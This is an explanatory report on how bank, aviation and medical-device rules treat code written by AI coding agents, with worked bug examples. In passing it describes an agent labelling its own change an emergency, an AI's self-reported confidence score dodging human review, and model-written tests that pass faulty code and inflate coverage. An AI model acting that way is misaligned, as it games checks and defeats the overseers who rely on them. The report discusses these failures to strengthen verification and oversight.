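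If the change goes live, restoring the old version prevents further duplicate payments but doesn't recover the money already sent. If the bank sends 200,000 payments an hour and loses one reply in 1,000, it would make roughly 200 duplicate payments an hour and have to ask the recipients to return the money. Yadav (2026) argues in *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure* that people can now rewrite payment code faster than anyone can check its reliability, so banks need new ways of verifying changes.

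Delaying every change also creates risk. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, warns in its *Response to Consultation* that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. A bank that takes two weeks to approve a security fix may be exposed for most of that time. Many banks therefore have an emergency procedure that puts the fix in first and completes the paperwork afterwards, but an AI agent shouldn't be able to label its own change an emergency.

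### What the rules cover

None of the main texts is specifically a rule about AI-generated code.

| Text | Date | Force | How it reaches AI-generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance | April 2026 | Guidance | It doesn't, except by leaving banks to govern what it excludes |
| UK joint statement | May 2026 | Reminder of existing duties | Cyber resilience and suppliers |
| US state examiners' playbook | September 2026 | Aid for examiners | Questions about AI, including generative AI |
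| OCC framework | November 2026 | Aid for examiners | Oversight of generative AI and agents |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Has applied since January 2025 | Law | Controls on every software change |
| Card industry security standard (PCI DSS) | Current version from 2024 | Contract | Review of a company's own software |

In April 2026 the three US federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of the models banks use to estimate things like whether a borrower will repay. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing rapidly. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules and has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance therefore covers neither Priya's agent nor the payment code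 it wrote.

Banks still have to control what the model risk guidance leaves out. Cutover's *Agents Can't Mark Their Own Homework* (2026) quotes a footnote telling them to choose those controls through their own risk management and governance. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticizes this approach for leaving bankers to work out how to handle agentic AI themselves. The gap is smaller for AI-generated code, because model risk guidance was never the main control on ordinary software. Federal information-security standards from 2001 already direct banks to consider separation of duties and controls on system changes, and to adopt the measures that suit them.

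The regulators also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Such a request invites comments and often comes before new guidance. The request doesn't seem to have appeared by early December.

**The OCC's framework for examiners.** By June, examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On November 4 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that applies mainly to generative AI and agents. It advises them to focus more on what could go wrong than on how advanced the model is. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

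That comparison can be misleading for coding agents. Priya's agent can't send a payment itself, but the code it drafts will handle every payment the bank sends. An examiner who treats the agent as a drafting tool because of its limited permissions would underestimate the risk.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes what a bank may document before it uses an agent, including who can run it, what data and systems it can reach, and which actions it can take. Those details would help an examiner notice when one person controls both the writing and the approval of code. The framework creates no new requirements, though Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks usually follow such guidance closely. The OCC disclosed that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that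 a person reviewed, edited and approved the document.

Examiners' influence depends partly on how freely they can criticize a bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make formal criticism harder, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

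State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September their umbrella group published a playbook of questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and risk tiers they may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The playbook covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026), and that category is broad enough to include coding agents. Many state-supervised banks are small and buy their main banking software from a supplier, so their examiners may learn more by asking how the supplier uses coding agents than by asking about the bank's own developers.

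The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the UK Treasury issued a joint statement on May 15, mainly about attackers using advanced AI. Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* (2026) lists the statement's five areas for action: governance, vulnerabilities, third parties, protection, and recovery. The statement adds no requirements. It applies to AI-generated code indirectly, because it calls on firms to manage cyber risks from their suppliers and from open-source software. Those risks would include a flaw in a library that a bank uses, whether a person or a model wrote the code. The FCA also collected examples of good and poor AI practice until June 19, for a publication planned for later in 2026.

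The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which dates from December 2022, applies to banks, payment companies, insurers and other financial firms. It doesn't mention AI-generated code, but it covers Priya's two agents more directly than the newer AI guidance does. DORA requires firms to record, test, approve and verify every change to their systems. Its detailed technical standards require the people who approve changes to be independent of those who request or make them. A bank would struggle to show that independence if one developer controlled both agents. The standards also require source-code reviews and plans for abandoning a change or recovering from a failed one.

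A bank that uses an online coding agent probably also has to treat the company behind it as a technology supplier under DORA. In November 2025, EU authorities named 19 suppliers as critical to finance and put them under direct oversight. Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses were on that first list, but OpenAI and Anthropic weren't.

Companies that handle card data agree by contract to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. If they review their own software by hand, someone other than the code's author must do the review, and management must approve the result. A developer who used an AI agent could argue that the model is the author and she is the reviewer. A stricter reading, in line with LLVM's policy, would treat the developer as the author and require someone else to review the code. The stricter reading is safer because otherwise a developer who used an agent would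 face fewer checks than one who wrote the code herself.

### What named firms have disclosed

Banks rarely publish their internal coding rules, so most of what is known comes from executives' statements, and many of those date from 2025.

JPMorgan restricted employees' use of ChatGPT in 2023. The next year it began giving them its own portal to outside companies' models, which lets the bank control which tools they use and where its data goes. Goldman Sachs's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, told CNBC in July 2025 that the bank would start with hundreds of copies of the coding agent Devin, supervised by human developers.

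Morgan Stanley has used AI more cautiously for old code. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that the bank's in-house tool had turned nine million lines into plain-English descriptions that developers could use to write modern versions. Developers still wrote the new code, though a mistake in a description could end up in it.

Citigroup also uses AI to review code. Its chief executive, Jane Fraser, told investors in October 2025 that AI had carried out about a million code reviews that year and was saving developers around 100,000 hours a week. She didn't say how many faults the reviews had caught or missed.

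Two financial companies that aren't banks have disclosed how much code AI writes:

- Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, put the share at about 40% of its daily code in September 2025. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wanted more than half by October, but added that people had to review and understand the code and that some parts of the business couldn't use it.
- Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, reported in February 2026 that it was merging over a thousand pull requests a week that contained no human-written code. People reviewed them, and the agents worked on isolated machines without access to live systems.

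These figures aren't comparable, because Coinbase reported a share of code and Stripe a number of pull requests. Neither figure measures how much of the code moves money. The companies also want to look modern to investors and customers. Their safeguards are probably a better guide to practice, and both companies still required a person to review the code.

### Why some supervisors doubt human review

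The OCC's framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system as it acts and can step in.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested in May that keeping overall accountability mattered more than having a human in the loop. In June, the FSB (2026) published a draft of 12 sound practices for using AI, and it published the final version in October. The limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's advice on oversight, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

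Suppose a bank's developers each submit five changes a week, and each change takes half an hour to review. Review then takes an average of 2.5 hours of each developer's week. If AI agents triple the number of changes, it takes 7.5 hours, nearly a full working day. Reviewers under that pressure may approve changes after a glance, leaving the bank with a record of human approval but little protection.

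Accountability doesn't depend on volume in the same way, and UK regulators have already enforced it over a software change. They fined TSB £48.65 million and its former chief information officer £81,620 after the bank's failed move to a new computer system in 2018. Executives who could face a personal fine have a reason to pay for better tests and to refuse changes they can't control.

But a fine comes after the damage, and an accountable executive still needs some way to find the duplicate-payment bug. Monitoring might reveal it within minutes, but by then the first payments will have gone out. Once live, the code will run thousands of times an hour without a human decision each time, so the review before installation may be the last time a person considers what it does. The evidence on how often reviewers catch such faults is mixed, which is a reason to improve the review of payment code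 rather than drop it.

A bank could reduce review time by examining only the riskiest changes closely. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes graduated human oversight for coding agents in regulated industries. In the invented bank, reviewers could spend half an hour on each of the 10% of changes that affect payments or customer accounts, and five minutes on each of the others. Review would then take about 1.9 hours of each developer's week, less than before the bank started using agents. The saving depends on sorting the changes correctly, which may be difficult because a small edit to a shared component might affect payments even if the edited code doesn't refer to them.

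Shankar S, responding to the FSB's draft as an individual, objected that it didn't require oversight to be independent of the system it oversees. One of the draft's triggers for human intervention was low confidence in the AI's output. If the agent produced that confidence score itself, a high score for its retry code would not have triggered a human check.

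## How do aerospace standards treat code written by AI?

For aircraft software whose failure would be most dangerous, aviation has long required someone other than the author to do much of the verification, however confident the author is.

The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and doesn't mention language models. A manufacturer that generates code with a tool can either show that the tool is trustworthy or verify everything it produces. Nobody has a practical way to show that a language model is trustworthy enough, so the manufacturer has to verify its output. AI-generated code can legally fly, but the manufacturer has to check it as thoroughly as code its engineers wrote.

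### What DO-178C requires

RTCA, a US standards body, publishes the airborne software standard DO-178C, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes an equivalent called ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept the standard as one way to show that software meets their safety rules, but it isn't law. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, a company can use another method if the method ensures equivalent software safety and EASA approves it for the specific product. Almost every manufacturer follows DO-178C.

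Regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous running. DO-178C therefore requires a company to meet a list of objectives for how it builds and checks the software, rather than a failure rate. The list is longer for software whose failure could do more harm.

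| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | Code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
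| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

An objective is something specific the company must demonstrate, for example that the source code follows its coding standard. "With independence" means that the person who verifies an item can't have developed it. Levels A and B have nearly the same objectives, but Level A requires independence for 12 more of them.

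The company also has to trace every piece of code to a requirement. Engineers write high-level requirements for what the software must do, then break them into low-level requirements precise enough to code from. They link each low-level requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. If some code has no requirement, they remove the code or write the missing requirement.

### Four tests for one line of code

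Ground spoilers are panels on an aircraft's wings that rise after landing. They destroy the wings' lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels and helps the brakes work. They must not rise in the air. Suppose a language model writes this line for an invented aircraft:

```c
deploy = armed && (weight_on_wheels || wheels_spinning);
```

The decision has the form A and (B or C). Three conditions can combine in eight ways, but Level A doesn't require all eight. It requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means that the tests show each condition changing the result independently. Four tests are enough, where T is true and F is false:

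| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Code deploys the spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | T | T | F | Yes |
| FTF | F | T | F | No |
| TFF | T | F | F | No |
| TFT | T | F | T | Yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, and the result changes. TTF and TFF do the same for weight on the wheels, and TFF and TFT for whether the wheels are spinning. Level B would require only two tests for this line, one for each outcome, and Level C would require only one.

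But suppose the requirement was that the spoilers deploy only when the pilot has armed them, there is weight on the wheels *and* the wheels are spinning. The model has written "or" instead of "and". Pilots arm spoilers before landing, so one faulty sensor could raise them in flight.

If the model also writes the tests by reading its own code, the expected result for TTF and TFT will be that the spoilers deploy, because that is what the code does. All four tests will pass, with full MC/DC. A tester who works from the requirement would use the same inputs but expect no deployment in those two cases, so both tests would fail.

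DO-178C therefore requires engineers to derive tests from requirements and measure coverage afterwards. If those tests don't reach some of the code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. An AI tool that generates tests from the code to fill the gap raises the coverage figure but hides the problem. Jama Software's *AI-Generated Code Risks* similarly contrasts tests from the model that wrote the code with tests linked to reviewed requirements. Jama sells software for managing requirements, but the spoiler example shows that the point is sound.

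If a model also wrote the low-level requirements, it could make the same mistake there. If it mistakenly put "or" in a requirement, a tester who followed it faithfully would expect the wrong answers too. To catch the mistake, someone would have to compare the low-level requirement with the high-level one above it, which DO-178C also requires for Levels A to C.

### Qualifying the tool

Compilers and code generators can introduce errors into airborne software, while checking tools can only fail to detect them. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that a company must qualify either kind of tool under a companion standard, DO-330, if it wants to rely on the tool without fully verifying its output.

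DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, and a tool that generates Level A code needs the strictest. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for avionics, compares the rigor of that level to that of Level A software. The tool's developer has to write requirements for the tool, trace its design and code to them, test it against them and control every version. The company that uses the tool then has to show that the qualified version suits its project.

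Some conventional code generators meet this standard. They use fixed rules to translate a diagram of the software's behavior into C, and the company can test the diagram and skip much of the checking of the C code.

A language model fits the process badly, partly because the same prompt can produce different code on different days. A company could reduce this variation by keeping a frozen copy of a model and turning off the randomness in its output. But variation is the smaller problem, because a frozen model could still write the same spoiler bug every time.

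The larger problem is that nobody can write complete requirements for the tool. A conventional generator accepts a limited set of diagram symbols, and its developer can specify the correct C for each one. A language model accepts any request in English, and its behavior comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can trace to a requirement. Updates also make qualification harder. Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between June and November 2026, and a company that had managed to qualify the June version would have had to requalify the tool to use the November one.

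### Verifying the output

Checking a tool's output instead of qualifying the tool is also how manufacturers usually handle compilers, so it isn't a loophole for AI. They test the compiled program and expect those tests to reveal the compiler's errors. At Level A, they also do extra checks on any compiled code that they can't trace directly to the source.

Aerospace teams can check generated code the same way they check handwritten code. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes a project in which a conventional generator, Embedded Coder, produced most of the code from a design model, and engineers wrote the code that joined the parts together. The team then ran the same analysis tool over the generated and manually refined code to look for breaches of the coding standard, data-flow problems and possible run-time errors.

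Fully verifying the spoiler line means reviewing it against its requirement, checking it against the coding standard, running tests derived from the requirement and measuring their coverage. At Level A, people other than the developer do much of this work. A manufacturer can do all of it without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the line.

The disadvantage is that the AI saves only the time spent writing code. If writing code takes 15% of a project's hours, a model that did it instantly would save at most 15%, and less if reviewers needed longer to understand code that no colleague had written. Automating verification would save more, but an AI that replaced a human reviewer would be a tool whose output nobody checked, so the company would have to qualify it. The company could use an unqualified model to draft tests if a person compared every expected result with the requirement.

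### Does it matter who wrote the code?

In marketing its Axivion code-analysis tool, Qt takes the position that it doesn't matter who or what wrote the code once it has passed every check. The tool treats AI-generated and human-written code identically. Qt's position is largely right as a reading of DO-178C, because the standard's objectives concern the software and the evidence for it, and they exist because people make mistakes too.

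The opposing view is that the process depends on the code's authors understanding the requirements, even though none of its objectives tests for this. An experienced engineer might question the spoiler requirement before coding it, because on a very wet runway the wheels can slide across the water without spinning up, and the spoilers would then stay down when the pilots most needed them. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and two people died. Its spoilers didn't deploy for about nine seconds after one side of the landing gear touched down, because neither of the conditions the software used to detect a landing had been met.

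Correct code might therefore implement a dangerous requirement. Tests derived from that requirement would all pass, so someone has to notice the danger by thinking about the aircraft. A current model may also flag it, especially if the engineer asks it to check the requirement for problems. But if she asks only for code and the model flags nothing, DO-178C gives her no reason to be suspicious.

AI-generated code can also contain design decisions that nobody recorded. Suppose a model adds a half-second delay so that a flickering sensor can't trigger the spoilers. The delay may be a good idea, but no higher-level requirement called for it. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and the company has to give it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. A human author would know she had added the delay, even if she forgot to report it, but a reviewer may have to discover one that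 a model added.

Where aerospace standards require independent review, teams must decide whether the engineer who prompted the model counts as the code's developer, as banks must under the card industry's rules. Again, it is safer to assume so and have someone else review the code.

In *Culture Clashes*, a conference paper about engineering safety-critical systems, Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn against both trusting language models too much and rejecting them without good reason. They conclude that the tools can bring substantial benefits but, without safeguards, are a significant source of development risk. One sensible safeguard is to record which requirements, code and tests a model produced, and whether a person has reviewed each one.

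Authorship is irrelevant only if DO-178C's checks also work equally well on any author's code. The standard doesn't explain why meeting its objectives makes software safe. The industry trusts it largely because aircraft with software built this way have a very good safety record. People, or generators that follow fixed rules, wrote that software, and the checks may suit their mistakes better than a model's. Nobody has enough flight experience with AI-generated code to know. So a manufacturer can meet the standard without knowing who wrote the code, but how safe that code is may still depend on its author.

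### What regulators have addressed

Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have issued a rule specifically about AI-generated source code. Most of their work on AI concerns models that run aboard an aircraft or support its operation. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes guidance on training data, explaining a model's behavior and monitoring it in service. Those issues don't arise for the spoiler line, because it is ordinary C once the model has written it.

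The FAA's 2024 roadmap covers AI in airborne and ground systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. It also touches on AI as a tool for developers. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, quote a passage from the roadmap suggesting that AI could generate documents for certification. The two NASA researchers set out to check whether any science supported such ideas. Generating these documents with AI is risky because, under DO-178C, they are much of the evidence that the code is safe.

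The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applied to the agency's own employees and contractors, not to manufacturers, and had a cancellation date of March 2026. In *BWB and AI*, the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions found no FAA rule or advisory circular on AI-based aircraft design. It thinks the FAA would treat an AI tool's output as ordinary design data that has to meet existing safety requirements. This is one firm's interpretation and concerns the design of whole aircraft, but it matches how DO-178C works for code.

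The European regulator, EASA, has come closer to addressing AI-written code. Its proposed specifications from November 2025 and draft guidance from June 2026 are about making AI systems trustworthy, but in a discussion paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also considered AI-based tools that approved aviation organizations use in their work. Such a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organization relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

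EASA didn't mention source code there, and the paper isn't binding, but a model that writes flight software fits the description. If taken literally, the word "independently" would require more independent checking of AI-generated code than of an engineer's code at Level C, where DO-178C requires independence for only five objectives.

EUROCAE and SAE, a US engineering society, have been working together on a standard for aviation products that contain machine learning, so this standard also concerns AI models in the product. SAE published Thomas and Wagner's paper too, but as a conference paper, not an SAE standard.

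Regulators have a way to consider alternatives to DO-178C. A joint EASA and FAA task force drew up 20 criteria for comparing other standards with it, and tried them on the car industry's ISO 26262. In *SW&AEH Task Force "Abstraction Layer" Report #3* (2024), the task force expects standards bodies and industry groups to use the criteria, and advises regulators against applying them to individual products. An industry group could therefore propose a process designed for AI-generated code, but a single manufacturer probably couldn't do so for its own product.

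### NASA's rules for generated code

One of NASA's own software rules, *SWE-146*, covers generated source code. A project manager must decide where the project may use generated code, check the tool that generates it, and verify the code by the same standards and processes as handwritten code. An earlier version required verification but didn't specify that the standards had to be the same.

NASA wrote its older guidance on this rule for conventional generators, and some of it doesn't suit language models. NASA described fully generated code as disposable because engineers could regenerate it from the design model. A language model might not produce the same code again from the same prompt, so a project has to preserve and control the code itself. The guidance also recommends checking every version of the tool, which would be a lot of work with an online model that its supplier keeps updating.

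Other parts still apply. NASA warned that code generators usually aren't qualified, so projects still need to test the output fully. It also recorded a lesson from the International Space Station, where a generator called Matrix X could cause serious problems unless engineers controlled its versions and tested its code in small units. Editing the generated code by hand could make those problems worse, which is relevant to AI-generated code because developers often edit it.

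NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* recommends limiting AI to uses that aren't safety-critical unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case. Most of this guidance concerns AI models inside NASA's systems, but it also refers readers to SWE-146, NASA's requirement on automatically generated source code. A cautious project manager might therefore apply the limit to AI-generated code, even though SWE-146 doesn't include it.

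NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) accepts AI-generated code in F´, an open-source flight software framework that ran on the Ingenuity Mars helicopter. Under JPL's *F´ Generative AI Usage Guidelines*, contributors are welcome to use AI to write code but must disclose all use of it. They should name the tool, identify the files or functions it helped with, and state whether they changed its output. They remain accountable for everything they submit, and should check the security implications with particular care in flight software.

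These disclosure rules are much more detailed than the ones the Linux developers dropped. They would help a later mission find AI-generated parts of F´ if contributors followed them and the mission checked the pull requests as well as the code. A NASA mission that uses F´ still has to verify its own software, because acceptance into the framework doesn't approve the code for any particular spacecraft.

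### Experiments and products

Makers of certified avionics have disclosed very little about whether language models write any of their flight code. Suppliers of development tools have disclosed more, because they are promoting their products. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* describes a product, GNAT Foundry, that combines AI-generated code with requirements tracing and formal proof, which uses mathematics to check that code has specified properties. The combination is promising because the proof doesn't depend on trusting the model. But the specification still has to be right, since code can be proved to match a mistaken specification and still behave dangerously.

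Published experiments offer only indirect evidence about aircraft software. *Using Large Language Models for Aerospace Code Generation* (He, Zhang and Lyu, 2025) tested models on aerospace tasks and found that good written descriptions of the code were crucial when it had to fit into a larger project. The models tested are now old, but the finding suggests that a company with careful low-level requirements has a better starting point than one with vague prompts.

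*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) compared how well C++ code from models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash follows MISRA, a family of coding rules that ban risky features of C and C++. DO-178C requires a coding standard, so such results are relevant to certification, but they cover only a small part of the evidence. The faulty spoiler line, for example, breaks no obvious coding rule, so a MISRA check might not catch it.

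## How do medical device rules treat code written by AI?

No US or EU medical device rule appears to address AI-generated code directly. Device makers can use it if they have the evidence they would need for any other code, and aircraft makers work under much the same terms. The device rules are looser than DO-178C, because they don't specify how much of the code tests must cover and don't generally require someone other than the author to check the code.

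### What IEC 62304 requires

Most manufacturers follow IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. It dates from 2006, with an amendment in 2015, and has three safety classes.

| Class | Worst harm the software could contribute to | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | Plan the work, write requirements, test the whole system, control versions and deal with reported faults |
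| B | An injury that isn't serious | Also design an architecture, check each unit of code and test how the units work together |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also write a detailed design for every unit and apply stricter criteria before accepting its code |

To choose the class, the manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, notes that the standard sets the probability of failure at 1. The manufacturer can lower the class with protection outside the software, such as a mechanical valve that limits the flow of a drug, but not by arguing that its programmers or AI model rarely make mistakes.

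Some clauses come close to requiring a record of AI use. In Class C, the development plan must cover the tools and methods that developers will use, which would naturally include a coding assistant. In Classes B and C, the manufacturer must also control any tool that could affect the software, such as a compiler. A coding assistant also affects the software, so the safer course is to record its name, version and settings, although a manufacturer could argue that an assistant is different because, unlike a compiler, it isn't needed to rebuild the program for every release.

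### Is it software of unknown provenance?

IEC 62304 has a separate category for software of unknown provenance (SOUP). The category covers generally available software that was not developed for use in a medical device, such as an operating system or an open-source library. It also covers previously developed software that lacks adequate records of its development.

AI-generated code can reasonably be classed as software of unknown provenance (SOUP). StarFish Medical, which designs devices for other companies, wants developers to check such code like any other software they include, and notes that it comes without documentation. Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* counts even a snippet from another project in the same organization as a possible source of SOUP. A model's output may draw on thousands of projects that the manufacturer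 has never seen.

On the other side, the model wrote the code for this device, nobody else can download it, and the manufacturer can keep records from the start. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) applies the term SOUP to the outside libraries that AI-generated code uses, and doesn't apply it to the code itself. (Vibe coding means accepting a model's code with little or no editing.)

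Labelling AI-generated code as SOUP changes which checks it gets. For SOUP in Classes B and C, a manufacturer identifies the supplier and version, specifies what the software has to do, and reviews any published list of its faults. A function that a model has just written has no version number or published list of faults. The SOUP label would also let the manufacturer skip the detailed design that Class C requires for its own code. Because the label could reduce scrutiny, it makes more sense to treat AI-generated code as the manufacturer's own. The exception might be a finished prototype whose creator kept no records, which fits the second definition of SOUP well.

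A new edition of the standard could settle the question, but probably not soon. The first committee draft, in 2025, drew nearly 1,500 comments, and the working group was preparing a second in July 2026. The Johner Institute doesn't expect a final draft before 2028 or publication before perhaps 2029. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* suggests publication could come as early as late 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the group still preparing a second committee draft that July.

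According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the draft replaces the three classes with two levels, and the upper level covers today's Classes B and C. Qualio, which sells quality-management software, lists new requirements for "AI planning (when applicable)" among the changes in the first draft. Those requirements may concern AI models in the product rather than AI coding tools.

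### The US quality regulation

On February 2, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced most of its own quality requirements for device makers with those of ISO 13485, an international standard. The standard's design clauses require a manufacturer to plan the work, assign responsibility for it, write down what the device must do, check the result and keep the evidence in a design file. These requirements also apply to code written by an AI coding assistant. The manufacturer may also have to assess the AI company under the clause on suppliers.

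The change removed the old regulation's explicit requirement that every formal design review include someone without direct responsibility for the work under review. ISO 13485 requires reviews to include people from the relevant departments and other specialists, but doesn't require any of them to be independent. A device maker could therefore let the person who prompted the model review the resulting code, although FDA guidance from 2002 recommends independent review where possible, especially for higher-risk software.

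### Software that makes the device

A day after the new regulation took effect, the agency issued FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). This guidance is a set of recommendations for the software that a manufacturer uses to make its devices or run its quality system, AI tools included. It excludes the checking of software in the device itself, so whether it applies depends on what the coding assistant does:

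- If the assistant writes a pump's alarm code, the guidance doesn't cover that code. The manufacturer follows the FDA's older guidance on software validation, which warns that testing alone often isn't enough.
- If it writes a script that tests finished pumps and rejects bad ones, the manufacturer has to validate the script. The FDA generally considers such software high-risk if people do little or no further checking.
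- If an agent files test results in the quality system, the agent itself becomes software that the manufacturer has to validate.

In the last two cases, the FDA recommends recording what the software is for, the risk if it fails, the tests, any problems they revealed, and why the software is acceptable. The record should also show who did the testing and when, with a signed approval where appropriate.

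An FDA example that exempts a debugger from the quality-system rules doesn't excuse manufacturers from validating a coding assistant's output. In the example, a developer uses the debugger while writing quality-system software and removes all of the debugger's content before anyone uses the program. The FDA still recommends making sure that the debugger works. A coding assistant is also a developer's tool, but its output stays in the program.

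### Cybersecurity and the parts list

US law requires a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components and versions in a product, for "cyber devices". These are, roughly, devices with software that can connect to the internet. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, reissued in February, recommends an SBOM for other devices too. The list should include the manufacturer's own components, outside components and everything those depend on. The manufacturer should also state whether each component is still supported, when support ends and which vulnerabilities are known.

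A software bill of materials (SBOM) doesn't show who wrote each line of code. If an AI assistant wrote an infusion pump's alarm function, the SBOM might only include it under an entry such as "pump firmware 4.2". If the assistant also added a library for sending messages to the hospital's network, the SBOM would have to list that library and its dependencies. A manufacturer that uses an assistant therefore needs to check every change for new components. It should also assess its own code for security risks, whether a person or the assistant wrote it.

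Manufacturers don't have to submit source code when they ask the FDA to allow a device on the market. An FDA reviewer would therefore normally see documents about the alarm function and have no way of telling that a model wrote the function's code.

The FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, and its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI concern models that operate as part of a device, which is a separate matter from using AI to write a device's code.

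### The European position

The EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including a managed life cycle, risk management, information security and testing. The Johner Institute considers the current version of IEC 62304 the state of the art, although the EU hasn't formally harmonized it. If the EU did, manufacturers who followed the standard could presume they met the matching legal requirements.

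For an infusion pump, the manufacturer also needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that an EU government has authorized to assess devices. GMP Compliance's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* explains that the notified body reviews the software's validation as part of the technical documentation. A manufacturer using a coding assistant needs the same documentation as any other, and the regulation does not require manufacturers to state who wrote the code.

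Team-NB (2026), the European association of notified bodies, lists its position papers up to June 30, and none appears to be about AI-generated source code. A questionnaire from Team-NB and its German counterpart (Team-NB and IG-NB, 2024) covers AI in medical devices. MDCG (2025), a group of national regulators, also covers AI in medical devices in its guidance on how the device rules fit with the EU's AI Act.

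### The pump that stays quiet

Suppose an infusion pump gives a patient a drug that keeps her blood pressure up and wears off within minutes. The pump sounds an alarm if something blocks the tube, air gets into it or the battery runs low. A nurse can silence an alarm for two minutes while he deals with it. A model drafts this function:

```c
bool sound_alarm(uint32_t now)   /* time in seconds */
{
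    if (now < silenced_until)
        return false;
    return tube_blocked || air_in_tube || battery_low;
}
```

The nurse silences a low-battery alarm and goes to find a charger. Thirty seconds later, the patient rolls onto the tube and blocks it. The pump makes no sound for another 90 seconds, and the patient gets none of the drug during that time.

If the model also wrote the tests, they might check that the sound stops when the nurse presses the button and returns after two minutes. The code passes both. Before release, the manufacturer needs something more like this:

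| Item | In this example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The drug stops flowing and nobody notices. The patient could die, so the software is Class C unless something outside it reduces the risk enough |
| Requirement | A new alarm sounds within two seconds, even if the nurse has silenced a different one |
| Review | An engineer who didn't prompt the model compares the code with the requirement and the detailed design |
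| Test | Silence a low-battery alarm, block the tube 30 seconds later and expect a sound within two seconds |
| Record | Links from the hazard to the requirement, the code version and the test result, with names, dates and any known faults that remain |

IEC 62304 doesn't require the independent engineer, but the rest of the table follows from its Class C requirements. The draft fails the test. To pass, the program has to track which alarms the nurse has silenced and keep sounding the others. A careful reviewer might ask what should happen if a blockage clears after its alarm is silenced, then returns a minute later. The requirement doesn't cover this, so the team has to decide and record its decision.

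MedTech Intelligence's *Why Gen AI is a Win for MedTech* recommends using AI to build test cases from requirements. That could work here if the model were given the requirement but not the faulty function, and a person checked the expected results.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get FDA clearance, argues that compliance comes from the evidence around the code, whether a person or a model wrote it. This is a fair description of the rules. Innolitics would keep a prototype's AI-generated algorithm and build a wrapper around it that rejects bad data, handles crashes and checks that the output is within limits. But only the test based on the requirement would catch the missing alarm, because the wrapper would accept silence as a normal output. Innolitics also starts by treating the algorithm as a black box, but a manufacturer of Class C software would eventually have to examine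 the code to document its detailed design.

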